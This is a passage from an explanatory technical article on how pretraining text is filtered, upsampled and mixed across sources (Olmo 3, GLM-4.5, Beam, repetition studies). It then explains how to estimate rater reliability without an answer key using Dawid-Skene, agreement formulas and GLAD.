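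A classifier similar to DCLM's then scored every page. The team divided the pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality tiers, which makes 480 groups. Within a topic, the repeat rate follows a curve. If $x$ is a page's quality percentile, from 0 for the worst page to 1 for the best, the rate is

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{for } x < a \\ C\,(x-a)^p\, e^{\lambda (x-a)} & \text{for } x \ge a \end{cases}$$

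Setting $a$ to 0.4 drops the worst 40 percent of every topic. A numerical search then finds values of $C$, $p$ and $\lambda$ for which the area under the curve equals the number of tokens wanted from the topic divided by the number available, and the average rate in the top tier is at most 7.

In a simple case, the developer wants exactly as many tokens from a topic as it holds, with $p = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$. The curve is then a straight line above the cut-off, and the area condition makes $C$ about 5.6. The model trains on pages in the top tier 3.2 times on average, pages at the 58th percentile once, and pages in the tier just above the cut-off 0.14 times. If the developer wanted 2.2 times as many tokens as the topic holds, the top tier would reach the limit of 7.

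Ettinger and colleagues tested the curve against plain cut-offs by training models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They simulated the data scarcity of the full run, which needed 4.51 trillion tokens of web text, so a stricter cut-off meant repeating the remaining text more times. They measured bits per byte, the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a correct answer, where lower is better.

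| Web text used | Questions and answers | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 percent, 1.1 passes | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Top 30 percent, 1.8 passes | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Top 10 percent, 5.6 passes | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Top 5 percent, 11.1 passes | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Upsampling curve | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

Among the cut-offs, the top 30 percent did best on questions and code, and the top 5 percent did best on mathematics. The curve beat all of them by a wide margin, but that margin may overstate its advantage. The researchers matched the cut-offs' repetition to that of the full run but designed the curve directly for a target of 100 billion tokens, so the two kinds of run may not have been equally short of text.

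### How much to take from each source

The area under a topic's curve depends on how much text the developer wants from that topic, which can't be determined from quality scores. For years developers set these proportions by hand. DoReMi, from 2023, was an early method for learning them. It first trains a small reference model on the sources in fixed proportions. It then trains a second small model, and keeps raising the weight of the sources on which this model's loss is furthest above the reference model's, because the model seems to have the most left to learn from them. The average weights over this second run become the proportions for the large model. If the method used the second model's loss alone, a source of random strings would take over the mixture, because its loss would always stay high.

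A person still has to choose the starting proportions for DoReMi. These usually match the sources' sizes, but it was unclear whether that was the best choice, so *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) reports three runs on the same corpus with different starting proportions.

DoReMi explores many mixtures within a single run. The method behind Olmo 3, which Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, set out in detail, trains many small models instead, each on its own fixed mixture. The models have 30 million parameters, and the method needs about three of them per source. For each benchmark task $i$, it then fits a formula that predicts the bits per byte from the mixture, $\hat f_i(p) = c_i + e^{A_i \cdot p}$, where $p$ lists the share of each source and $c_i$ and $A_i$ come from the fit. The last step finds the mixture that solves

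$$\min_p \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat f_i(p) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad p_j \le \frac{k N_j}{R}$$

The first term is the average predicted score over $n$ tasks. The second penalizes mixtures far from $p_0$, where each source's share is proportional to its size. The penalty helps because the predictions come from tiny models and are imperfect. When Chen and colleagues left it out, the chosen mixture had a better predicted score but trained a worse 1-billion-parameter model.

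The condition on the right is the token limit. Source $j$ holds $N_j$ tokens, the run needs $R$, and $k$ is the maximum number of passes over a source. If a source holds 5 percent as many tokens as the run needs, giving it 40 percent of the mixture would take eight passes. With $k = 4$, its share can't exceed 20 percent.

The mixture changed a good deal as Chen and colleagues relaxed the limit. The share of pages on software development rose and the share of literature fell. Much of the literature had apparently been included only because more useful text would have had to be repeated too many times. Applying the limit only in the last step gave a score of 0.765 bits per byte. Restricting the small models' mixtures as well gave a worse score of 0.786, probably because those models then covered a narrower range of mixtures.

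In Olmo 3, this procedure produced very unequal repeat rates.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the training mix | Average repeat rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Research papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
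| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

The mathematical pages got 4.5 passes and Wikipedia got less than one, an order that a ranking by editorial care would probably not have produced. The source weights are chosen to lower the loss on a set of benchmarks that includes a lot of mathematics and code, so they reflect any bias in that set. For web topics, the learned mixture improved the average score by 0.056 bits per byte over natural proportions, though 13 of 54 tasks got slightly worse. When Ettinger and colleagues optimised a mixture for mathematics alone, the mathematics score improved from 0.617 to 0.586 (lower is better), while the code score worsened from 0.489 to 0.497.

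They also tested the two methods separately and together. Choosing topics alone gave 1.005 on questions, 0.778 on mathematics and 0.872 on code. The quality curve alone gave 1.022, 0.821 and 0.809, and the two combined gave 0.993, 0.758 and 0.783. The combination had the lowest, and so best, score on all three, which suggests that topic and quality are partly separate sources of improvement. The quality curve's scores here still beat every cut-off in the table, but they are clearly worse than in the earlier comparison, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

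### Tiers in two production models

The Chinese company Zhipu AI used a similar rule for its model GLM-4.5. According to its technical report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), the company sorted web pages into buckets by quality score, dropped the lowest bucket, and repeated the higher ones. Training went through the top bucket more than 3.2 times. The company wanted to emphasize widely useful knowledge while still covering rarer facts.

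Repeating high-scoring pages also repeats the classifier's mistakes. Zhipu found that the classifier had given high scores to large numbers of similar pages that software had generated from templates. Each one in the top bucket would have counted more than three times. Standard near-duplicate detection missed them because it compares wording, so Zhipu added a step that compares numerical representations of the pages' content.

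Reflection followed Olmo 3's approach for the English web pages in Beam and tested its parts separately. To calculate compute efficiency, the company trained a baseline recipe at several sizes and fitted a curve to the validation loss, $L_{\text{base}}(C) = aC^b + c$, where $C$ is the compute used, $c$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and $b$ is negative. A new recipe that reaches loss $L$ with compute $C$ has an efficiency of

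$$\text{CE} = \frac{1}{C}\left(\frac{L-c}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

The bracketed term, raised to the power $1/b$, is the compute that the baseline would have needed. This measure makes small differences in loss look large. If $b$ were −0.1, a recipe that cut the removable part of the loss by 3 percent would have an efficiency of about 1.36. Reflection treated changes of less than 5 percent as noise.

Small test runs can also understate the effect of repeating data. A run one-hundredth as long as the final one could draw all its data from the best tier without repeating a page, which would make strict filtering look better than it would be in the final run. Reflection therefore shrank the available data in proportion to each run's length, so that every run repeated its sources about as often as the final one would.

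After comparing classifiers under a fixed repeat schedule, the company held its own classifier fixed and varied the schedule. When it sampled uniformly from the top tiers, keeping three of the twenty worked best at the smallest size and keeping six worked best at the largest. The final run would be much bigger than any of these, so the company kept nine tiers, or 45 percent of the web tokens, which was a sensible guess from the trend. On the final budget, nine tiers needed about 1.5 passes each, while three would have needed about 4.5.

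Once the nine tiers were fixed, using a repeat rate that fell across them from a maximum of about 2 was roughly 10 percent more compute-efficient than sampling uniformly. Replacing DCLM's classifier with Reflection's had improved compute efficiency by about 35 percent. The two figures have different baselines, but ranking the pages well seems to have mattered more here than the exact shape of the repeat-rate curve.

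It is less clear why larger models did better with more tiers. Shrinking the data should have kept the number of passes about the same at every model size, so extra repetition in the larger runs is an unlikely explanation. Larger models may learn more from text of middling quality, or repeated text may reduce their performance more.

### Ten passes over a tenth of the data

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) examines how strictly a developer can filter data before repetition outweighs the benefit. It compares RefinedWeb, a set of pages filtered only by simple rules, with DCLM's corpus, the tenth of RefinedWeb that DCLM's classifier rated best. Ten passes over DCLM's corpus therefore use as many tokens as one pass over RefinedWeb.

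The strict set won at several compute budgets, but only after the researchers raised the weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and makes repeated text harder to memorise. They suggest raising it roughly with the square root of the number of passes. The table gives core scores for models with 12.6 billion parameters, each trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM text. Runs with more passes used fewer unique tokens.

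| Passes over the strict set | Usual weight decay | Doubled weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 |

Even with the better setting, ten passes over the same text scored 2.7 points below a single pass over ten times as much equally good text. But a developer who has used up the good text doesn't have that option, and the alternative to repeating it is using worse text.

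The result also depended on the number of training tokens per parameter. When that number was low, repeating the strict set many times could give worse results than a single pass over RefinedWeb. Fang and colleagues expect the same reversal when data is much scarcer than compute, because a few passes over the looser set would then probably beat many passes over the strict one.

In further experiments they set the number of copies of each document separately, always training models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens. When they could choose from the full DCLM corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens, there was enough good text that they had no reason to repeat any. Taking the best documents once gave a core score of 46.1, compared with 44.6 for four copies of an even more select group and 44.4 for a random sample.

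They then cut the supply until it had only enough distinct text for about a third of the run. The best rule was now to increase the number of copies steadily with quality, up to five. It scored 41.2, while repeating all the text equally and using five copies of the best documents each scored 40.4. The margins are small, and the MMLU scores were only a few points above guessing. Still, the ranking of the rules fits the five-tier example, where a falling rate makes sense only because the top tiers can't fill the budget.

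### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues went further and asked which data is best when compute is no obstacle. For each dataset $D$, they looked for the lowest loss that a model could reach with any number of parameters $M$ and any number of training steps $N$:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\star}(D) = \min_{M,\,N}\; \ell(D, M, N)$$

Most filtering studies fix the amount of compute and compare choices of training text. This favours filters, because each bad page takes the place of a good one. With unlimited passes over the data, a bad page doesn't displace a good one, so it can lower the score only if the model learns something harmful from it.

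The researchers couldn't train on all of Common Crawl, so they drew random pools of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from it and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. On the smallest pool, they compared the unfiltered text with the output of each of five filters. One loose filter dropped pages with too much repetition and kept 45.3 percent of the text. Another loose filter dropped pages with fewer than two occurrences of common English words such as "the" and "of" and kept 50.4 percent. The other three were the English filter, the full set of simple rules and the whole DCLM pipeline.

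The main score was the average loss on three other text collections: a cleaned web corpus, FineWeb-Edu's educational pages and a set of machine-written texts. None resembles raw web text, so the test did not favour the unfiltered pool.

For models with 15 million parameters, training on the unfiltered pool gave worse results than training on any of the first four filtered sets, and the gap showed no sign of closing. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the pool gave better results than all five filtered sets after enough training. The lowest loss in the comparison, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the unfiltered pool. Results on three easy benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

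DCLM's filter left only 14 million tokens of the smallest pool, which may have been too little to train a large model on. The researchers therefore gave the DCLM runs 100 million tokens, more than the simple rules had left, but training on the full pool still gave better results. This makes lack of text a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the pool was still nearly seven times larger.

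### Crossing points

How long a model must train before the unfiltered pool overtakes the best result from filtered text depends on the sizes of the model and the pool. Mohri and colleagues measured this by comparing the pool with one filtered version, the text that passes the full set of simple rules. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the unfiltered pool overtook the best filtered result after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. A pool 15 times as large therefore needed about 150 times as much training, 100 billion tokens instead of about 0.7 billion.

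Unfiltered text overtook filtered text sooner with larger models. For a model with 80 million parameters, unfiltered text did better on the smallest pool but never on the largest. Longer training couldn't make up for the model's small size, because the loss could start rising again after about a hundred passes, even with well-chosen weight decay.

### Random words and shuffled pages

Mohri and colleagues also added junk to the 670-million-token pool to see what it would take to hurt a model. One kind was made-up words in random order, each a random string of three to eight letters. The other was new web pages with their words shuffled.

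Shuffled pages and random strings both hurt the smallest model. At 330 million parameters, models trained on the pool plus shuffled pages eventually did better than those trained on the pool alone, except when the shuffled text was eight times the size of the pool, the largest amount tested. The loss in that run was still falling when it ended. Shuffled pages keep some information, since a page that contains "Paris" is still likely to contain "France". Random strings, which have no such information, mostly just slowed learning, and the slowdown shrank as the models grew. A small amount of them helped slightly, perhaps by discouraging memorisation.

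The likely explanation is that a large model can detect from a few words that a page is shuffled, then predict more shuffled text without changing its predictions for ordinary prose. Consistent with this, the model trained on shuffled pages lost its advantage when the researchers scored only the first token of each document, which has no earlier text to show what kind of page it is.

They support this with a simple mathematical model, a linear predictor of limited rank $r$ that has to learn several tasks whose inputs don't overlap. Its smallest possible error, beyond unavoidable noise, is $\sum_{j>r} \sigma_j^2$, where $\sigma_j$ measures how much there is to learn in the $j$-th largest component. If the rank is too low, the tasks compete and the predictor can't learn the smaller components. If the rank is high enough, the sum is zero and the predictor can learn every task. On this view,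 junk is one more task, which a large model can learn with almost no loss on the others. A transformer is far more complicated than a linear predictor, so this result makes the finding plausible but doesn't prove much about real models.

### How much compute would no filter need?

To estimate when unfiltered text would win on the whole 240-trillion-token archive, Mohri and colleagues extrapolated the crossing points twice, assuming first 600 training tokens per parameter and then four passes over the pool. Both estimates were near $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs so far, $5 \times 10^{26}$, and ten times one forecast for 2030.

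The study approximates compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that formula, $10^{30}$ operations at 600 tokens per parameter would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on 42 passes over the archive. With the same compute but only four passes, the model would have about 170 trillion parameters.

The fits are close, with $R^2$ above 0.99, but each has at most five points, one per model size, and the full archive is 24,000 times larger than the largest pool tested. The estimate for the full archive also compares unfiltered text only with the simple rules, not with DCLM's stricter selection or a weighted mixture like Beam's. The figure of $10^{30}$ suggests that the crossing is far off for the whole archive, but the exact power of ten seems unreliable.

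### Compute, scarcity and model size

Fang and colleagues found that ten passes over strictly filtered text beat one pass over a looser set, while Mohri and colleagues found that a single pass over raw web text could beat any number of passes over filtered text. The studies used very different amounts of data per parameter, which may explain the apparent conflict. The 12.6-billion-parameter models in the first study saw 20 tokens per parameter. In the second, training a 1-billion-parameter model on raw text overtook training it on filtered text after fewer than one token per parameter. A model that large for its data quickly memorises a small filtered set and has plenty of capacity left for odd text. This fits Fang and colleagues' finding that repetition worked worse with few tokens per parameter.

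The studies also used different tests. Fang and colleagues used benchmark tasks, while Mohri and colleagues relied mainly on the loss on other texts. Strict classifier filters can improve benchmark results while making that loss worse.

With five tiers of 1 trillion tokens each, a developer with a budget of 1 trillion should probably take the top tier once. With 4 trillion, repeating higher tiers more often than lower ones looks best. With 40 trillion, the choice is between twenty passes over the top two tiers and eight over all five. A large model would probably do better with all five, either repeated equally or with slightly more passes over the higher tiers. Beam's tests support this, since the best share of the corpus to use grew with scale.

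Most developers are still far from the last case. By the same formula, Beam's pretraining took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, some 300,000 times fewer than the estimate for the full archive. It also used about 1,000 tokens per active parameter (one the model uses on a given token). Fang and colleagues found that strictly filtered text held up better under repetition when there were many tokens per parameter. For a company in that position, filtering and weighting remain well worth doing. The finding about unfiltered text matters more to developers with a small pool of text and spare compute, such as those working in a language with few web pages, though none of these studies tested that case.

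### False text that looks good

Mohri and colleagues list several things they did not test. All their models were dense, so they used every parameter for every token, while Beam and GLM-4.5 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time and may be less stable on messy data. The pools came from before 2023 and so probably held little AI-generated text. Small random samples also have fewer duplicates than the full archive. The researchers gave every page in a dataset the same weight, so they compared only keeping text with dropping it. A repeat rate that falls as quality falls but stays above zero, which they did not try, might well beat both.

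The biggest gap concerns false text that looks good. A model can recognise junk, but a well-written page with a wrong fact doesn't look like junk. The researchers' brief search for contradictions in Common Crawl covered only a few exam subjects.

Their appendix shows when a filter would help. It assumes that a well-trained model gives an answer in proportion to how often similar training text gives it. Let $t$ be the share of the relevant text that has the right answer, and let $k_T$ and $k_F$ be the fractions of true and false text that the filter keeps. After filtering, the probability of the right answer is

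$$t' = \frac{t}{t + (1-t)\,k_F/k_T}$$

The filter helps only if it keeps a smaller fraction of the false text than of the true text. It can help little on exam topics because $t$ is already high; for the astronomy questions in their search, $t$ was about 0.94.

The results could be much worse for an obscure topic. Suppose nine in ten pages about a little-known drug are polished but wrong, and the rest are clumsy but accurate. If a quality classifier keeps 90 percent of the polished pages and 30 percent of the clumsy ones, the chance of a right answer falls from 10 percent to less than 4. Repeating the top tiers would lower it further if the polished pages also scored higher among the pages kept. Training on every page would leave it at only 10 percent.

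## Estimating a rater's reliability without an answer key

Raters differ in reliability, just as web pages differ in quality, and a developer who collects their labels usually has no list of right answers to check them against. The simplest remedy is to take a majority vote among several raters, but this counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. It would be better to weight raters by reliability. Measuring reliability requires the right answers, though, and finding those requires knowing which raters to trust, so the solution is to estimate both together.

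*Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with three workers who judged whether pairs of product names, such as "iPad Two" and "iPad 2nd generation", referred to the same product.

| Pair | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | different | no answer | same | same |
| 2 | same | different | different | different |
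| 3 | same | different | different | different |
| 4 | different | same | different | different |
| 5 | different | same | different | different |
| 6 | different | different | same | same |

A majority vote ties on pair 1 and gets pair 6 wrong. If the tie goes to "same", worker A has three mistakes when judged against the majority, B has two and C has one. One simple method divides each worker's mistakes by the largest number of mistakes and uses the negative logarithm of the result as the worker's weight, which gives 0 for A, 0.41 for B and 1.10 for C. In a second vote with these weights, C's answer wins on pair 6 and all six answers are right. This was partly luck, because if the tie had gone the other way, every worker would have had two mistakes and a weight of zero.

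### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard model for this problem comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often individual observers made errors in patient records when nobody knew the true response. In their model, every item has a true label that nobody sees, and a share $\pi_k$ of the items has the true label $k$. Each rater $j$ has a confusion matrix, a table whose entry $\theta_{j,k,l}$ is the probability that the rater answers $l$ when the true label is $k$. Zheng and colleagues give this example for a yes-or-no question:

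| True label | Rater answers "yes" | Rater answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| No | 0.3 | 0.7 |

This rater leans towards "yes", which a single accuracy figure would not show.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, write the probability of all the observed labels $y_{ij}$ as

$$P(y) = \prod_i \sum_k \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

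The last part multiplies the raters' probabilities, which is valid only if their errors are independent given the truth. Among items with the same true label, knowing that one rater is wrong must not change the probability that another is wrong. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) acknowledges that this assumption simplifies reality but calls the model a workhorse of the field.

Dawid and Skene fitted the model with expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between guessing the truth and grading the raters. It needs a starting guess, often the majority vote. In the expectation step, a program uses the current estimates to compute the probability $\gamma_{ik}$ that item $i$ has the true label $k$:

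$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}}{\sum_m \pi_m \prod_j \theta_{j,m,y_{ij}}}$$

Suppose both labels are equally common, the rater in the table answers "yes", and another rater, who is right 90 percent of the time, answers "no". The products are $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.04$ for "yes" and $0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.135$ for "no", so the probability that the correct label is "yes" is 23 percent.

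In the maximization step, the program grades each rater against these probabilities and updates the share of each label among the $N$ items:

$$\theta_{j,k,l} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{ik}\,\mathbf{1}(y_{ij}=l)}{\sum_i \gamma_{ik}}, \qquad \pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \gamma_{ik}$$

The sums for a rater cover only the items that the rater labelled, and an item whose true label is uncertain counts only in part. If a rater answered "yes" to two items whose probabilities of "yes" are 0.9 and 0.8, and "no" to a third whose probability is 0.3, the estimated chance that this rater recognises a true "yes" is $(0.9+0.8)/(0.9+0.8+0.3)$, or 85 percent.

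The program repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to preference comparisons. It notes that the likelihood rises with each round but that the procedure may settle on a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists. In 1979 nobody knew when the ratings alone were enough to determine the raters' error rates. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) lists later proofs that they are enough in various special cases.

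### Why agreement can reveal accuracy

Comparing raters with one another can show how accurate they are. The simplest case is a question with two possible answers, coded as +1 and −1, where each rater is equally accurate whichever answer is right. If rater $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, let $a_i = 2p_i - 1$. A perfect rater has $a_i = 1$, a rater who guesses at random has $a_i = 0$, and a rater who is always wrong has $a_i = -1$.

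Each label $X_i$ equals $G V_i$, where $G$ is the true answer and $V_i$ is +1 if the rater is right and −1 if not. The average of $V_i$ is $a_i$. Multiplying two raters' labels cancels the truth, because $G^2 = 1$, and independence turns the average of the product into a product of averages:

$$C_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[X_i X_j] = \mathbb{E}[V_i V_j] = a_i a_j$$

A developer can measure $C_{ij}$ without an answer key. It is the share of items on which the two raters agree minus the share on which they disagree. Three raters give three such products, which is enough to solve for three unknowns, as Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, show:

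$$a_1^2 = \frac{C_{12}\,C_{13}}{C_{23}}$$

Suppose one rater, Ann, is right 90 percent of the time, and two others, Ben and Cal, are each right 60 percent of the time, so their $a$ values are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. Ann agrees with Ben on 58 percent of items, and with Cal on 58 percent, so the product of the $a$ values is 0.16 for each pair. Ben and Cal agree on 52 percent, so their product is 0.04. The formula recovers Ann's value from these agreement rates alone, as $\sqrt{0.16 \times 0.16 / 0.04} = 0.8$.

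If raters' errors are independent, they can agree more often than chance only because their labels follow the truth. Ben and Cal barely agree with each other, but both agree more often with Ann, so Ann's labels must follow the truth more closely than theirs.

### How much each vote should count

Once the accuracies are known, the best weights follow from the rules of probability. Assume that both answers are equally common. A rater with accuracy $p$ votes +1 with probability $p$ if +1 is right and with probability $1-p$ if it is wrong. A vote for +1 therefore multiplies the odds in its favour by $p/(1-p)$, and a vote for −1 divides them by the same amount. Independent votes multiply together, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

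$$\ln\frac{P(+1 \mid x)}{P(-1 \mid x)} = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is rater $i$'s vote. Bonald and Combes prove that choosing +1 when the sum is positive and −1 when it is negative gives the fewest errors.

Ann's weight is $\ln 9 = 2.20$, and Ben and Cal have 0.41 each. Ann therefore outvotes the two of them together, and when they both disagree with her, she is right 80 percent of the time. The weighted vote always follows Ann and is right 90 percent of the time, while an unweighted majority vote of the three is right only 79 percent of the time, which is worse than asking Ann alone.

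A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero. A rater who is right only 20 percent of the time gets −1.39, so each of their votes counts as evidence for the opposite answer. A rater with 100 percent accuracy gets an infinite weight and overrules everyone else, which is dangerous when that accuracy is only an estimate.

With an uneven confusion matrix, the weight also depends on the answer. For the rater who leans towards "yes", a "yes" has a weight of $\ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.98$, while a "no", which is less expected, is stronger evidence and has a weight of $\ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25$.

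Weighting does not always change the outcome. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) studies when a plain majority vote is already optimal. For example, three raters who are right 70, 65 and 60 percent of the time have weights of 0.85, 0.62 and 0.41. Any two of these weights add up to more than the third, so the weighted vote always matches the majority. The weights would help only in judging how confident to be in the result.

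### When raters copy each other

Now let Cal copy Ben's answers. Each is still right 60 percent of the time, so their products with Ann stay at 0.16, but Ben and Cal never disagree and their product rises from 0.04 to 1. The same formula gives

$$a_{\text{Ann}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{1}} = 0.16, \qquad a_{\text{Ben}} = a_{\text{Cal}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times 1}{0.16}} = 1$$

The estimated accuracies are 100 percent for Ben and Cal and 58 percent for Ann. A vote weighted by these estimates always follows Ben and Cal, so it is right 60 percent of the time instead of 90. More labels from the same three people wouldn't expose the mistake, because two perfect raters and one who is right 58 percent of the time would produce the same pattern of labels. A fourth rater who works independently and does better than guessing would help, because no set of accuracies could then fit the products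 for all six pairs of raters.

Someone checking the data might suspect two raters who never disagree, but partial copying is harder to notice. If Cal copies Ben on a random half of the items, the two agree 76 percent of the time, and the formula gives them each a rating of 86 percent and Ann 61 percent.

Raters who share a viewpoint or coordinate their votes can cause the same failure, and so can language models that act as raters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that such models share training data and methods, so their errors tend to coincide. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the Dawid-Skene method was less accurate than a majority vote on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another (70.7 percent against 72.0). It was slightly more accurate on another of the four datasets (89.5 percent against 88.7). Keeping only the best model from each family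 left seven judges equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, because the best models erred on the same hard items.

### Mirror images

The agreement formula gives the square of $a$, so it can't determine the sign. If Ann were right 10 percent of the time and Ben and Cal 40 percent, all three products would be the same as before. Bonald and Combes resolve this by assuming that the raters' average $a$ is positive. Starting EM from the majority vote amounts to much the same assumption, which is usually reasonable but can fail on particular questions. Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, cite a study in which more than 60 percent of people confidently accepted that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, though the capital is Harrisburg.

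At least three raters must also provide some information. With only two, the developer knows only the product of their reliability values, and a product of 0.16 could come from 0.8 and 0.2 or from 0.4 and 0.4.

EM can fail even when the ratings determine the answer. Bonald and Combes simulated 50 raters, of whom two were right 95 percent of the time, two were wrong 95 percent of the time, and the other 46 were barely better than guessing. After ten rounds, EM got 40.4 percent of the answers wrong. A method based directly on the agreement formula got 19.2 percent wrong, close to the 18.1 percent for a weighted vote that used the true accuracies.

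### Too few labels

The formula assumes the products are known exactly, but in practice the developer estimates them from a limited sample. Ben and Cal, working independently, should agree on 52 items in 100 on average. In a given sample of 100, there is more than a one-in-three chance that they agree on 50 or fewer, which makes the estimated product zero or negative and the formula unusable. Even with 10,000 items, the usual sampling error in that one product can put the estimate of Ann's accuracy anywhere between about 86 and 96 percent. Bonald and Combes prove that no method can avoid this problem. Halving the informative raters' $a$ values multiplies the number of items needed by roughly 16.

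Few raters label nearly that many items. In the crowd datasets that Zheng and colleagues studied, most workers answered few questions and a small number answered many. Bonald and Combes dropped raters with fewer than ten labels, because otherwise none of the methods they tested consistently did as well as a majority vote.

EM's estimates for such raters also tend to be overconfident. Pullin and colleagues note that it often estimates probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. A rater with three labels, all apparently right, could get an accuracy of 100 percent and an infinite weight. They therefore add a prior, which works roughly like imaginary earlier ratings. Their default is equivalent to eight ratings for each true label, 60 percent of them correct. A rater who is right three times out of three then gets an estimated accuracy of $(4.8+3)/(8+3)$, or 71 percent, and a weight of about 0.89. Another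 remedy is partial pooling, in which each rater's estimate also uses the other raters' data, so a newcomer's estimate starts near the group's average.

Sparse data is a bigger problem when there are more possible answers, since a five-point scale gives every rater a matrix with 25 cells. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) combined five language models' ratings of news summaries and measured how closely the resulting ranking matched human ratings. With 1,600 summaries, the Dawid-Skene method had a rank correlation of 0.555, compared with 0.521 for a simple average. With 50 summaries, the two were almost equal, at 0.529 and 0.526. Ahn's own method, which describes each rater with five numbers instead of 25, had a correlation of 0.550 on the small sets, so a simpler description of each rater can work better when data is scarce.

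### Hard items

Raters' errors can coincide because some items are harder than others. If three raters are always right on half the items and guess on the rest, each is right 75 percent of the time. Independent errors would then give products of 0.25, but the raters always agree on the easy half, which raises the products to 0.5. The formula therefore estimates each rater's accuracy at 85 percent.

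Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), added difficulty to the model. Their method, GLAD, gives each rater an ability $\alpha_i$ and each item an easiness $\beta_j$, which is always positive, and assumes that

$$P(\text{rater } i \text{ is right on item } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i \beta_j}}$$

A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88 percent of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 55 percent of the time on an item with an easiness of 0.1. On a completely ambiguous item, every rater can only guess. EM estimates the abilities, the easiness values and the true labels together. A rater who is mostly wrong gets a negative ability, which reverses that rater's votes.

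In a simulation where half the images were hard, GLAD got 4.5 percent of labels wrong, compared with 8.4 percent for the Dawid-Skene method and 11.2 percent for a majority vote. Whitehill and colleagues then asked online workers to judge whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment or were merely social. GLAD's labels matched those of trained experts on 78.1 percent of the images, compared with 71.9 percent for the majority vote.

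GLAD multiplies ability by easiness, whereas the standard models in test theory subtract difficulty from ability. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) tests these models without an answer key. In the simplest one, the chance of a right answer is $\sigma(\theta_i - \beta_j)$, where $\theta_i$ is the rater's ability and $\beta_j$ now stands for difficulty. A rater with an ability of 1 has only a 12 percent chance on an item with a difficulty of 3. This allows for trick questions that most people get wrong, like the one about Pennsylvania. Under GLAD, a rater with positive ability always has at least a 50 percent chance. On six crowd datasets, the standard models gave steadier results than most alternatives but were not always the best.

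### Gains on real crowds

Independent comparisons have found smaller and less consistent gains than papers introducing new methods report. Zheng and colleagues tested 17 methods on five crowdsourced datasets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of them on the four datasets where workers chose among fixed answers.

| Task | Answers per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | GLAD |
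|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two names mean the same product? | 3 | 89.7 | 93.7 | 92.2 |
| Is a tweet positive about a company? | 20 | 93.3 | 96.0 | 95.2 |
| How relevant is a document? | 4.9 | 54.2 | 61.3 | 53.6 |
| How adult is a website? | 8.4 | 36.0 | 36.1 | 36.5 |

The 1979 Dawid-Skene method beat the majority vote by 3 to 7 points on three tasks and made almost no difference on the fourth. No method was best on every task, but those with confusion matrices generally did better than those with a single accuracy for each worker. In the product task, workers were much better at recognising different products than identical ones, which a single accuracy can't represent. One visible difference is enough to show that two products aren't the same, while confirming a match means checking every detail. The Dawid-Skene method scored 71.6 on F1, which reflects how well a method finds the true matches,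 compared with 59.1 for the majority vote.

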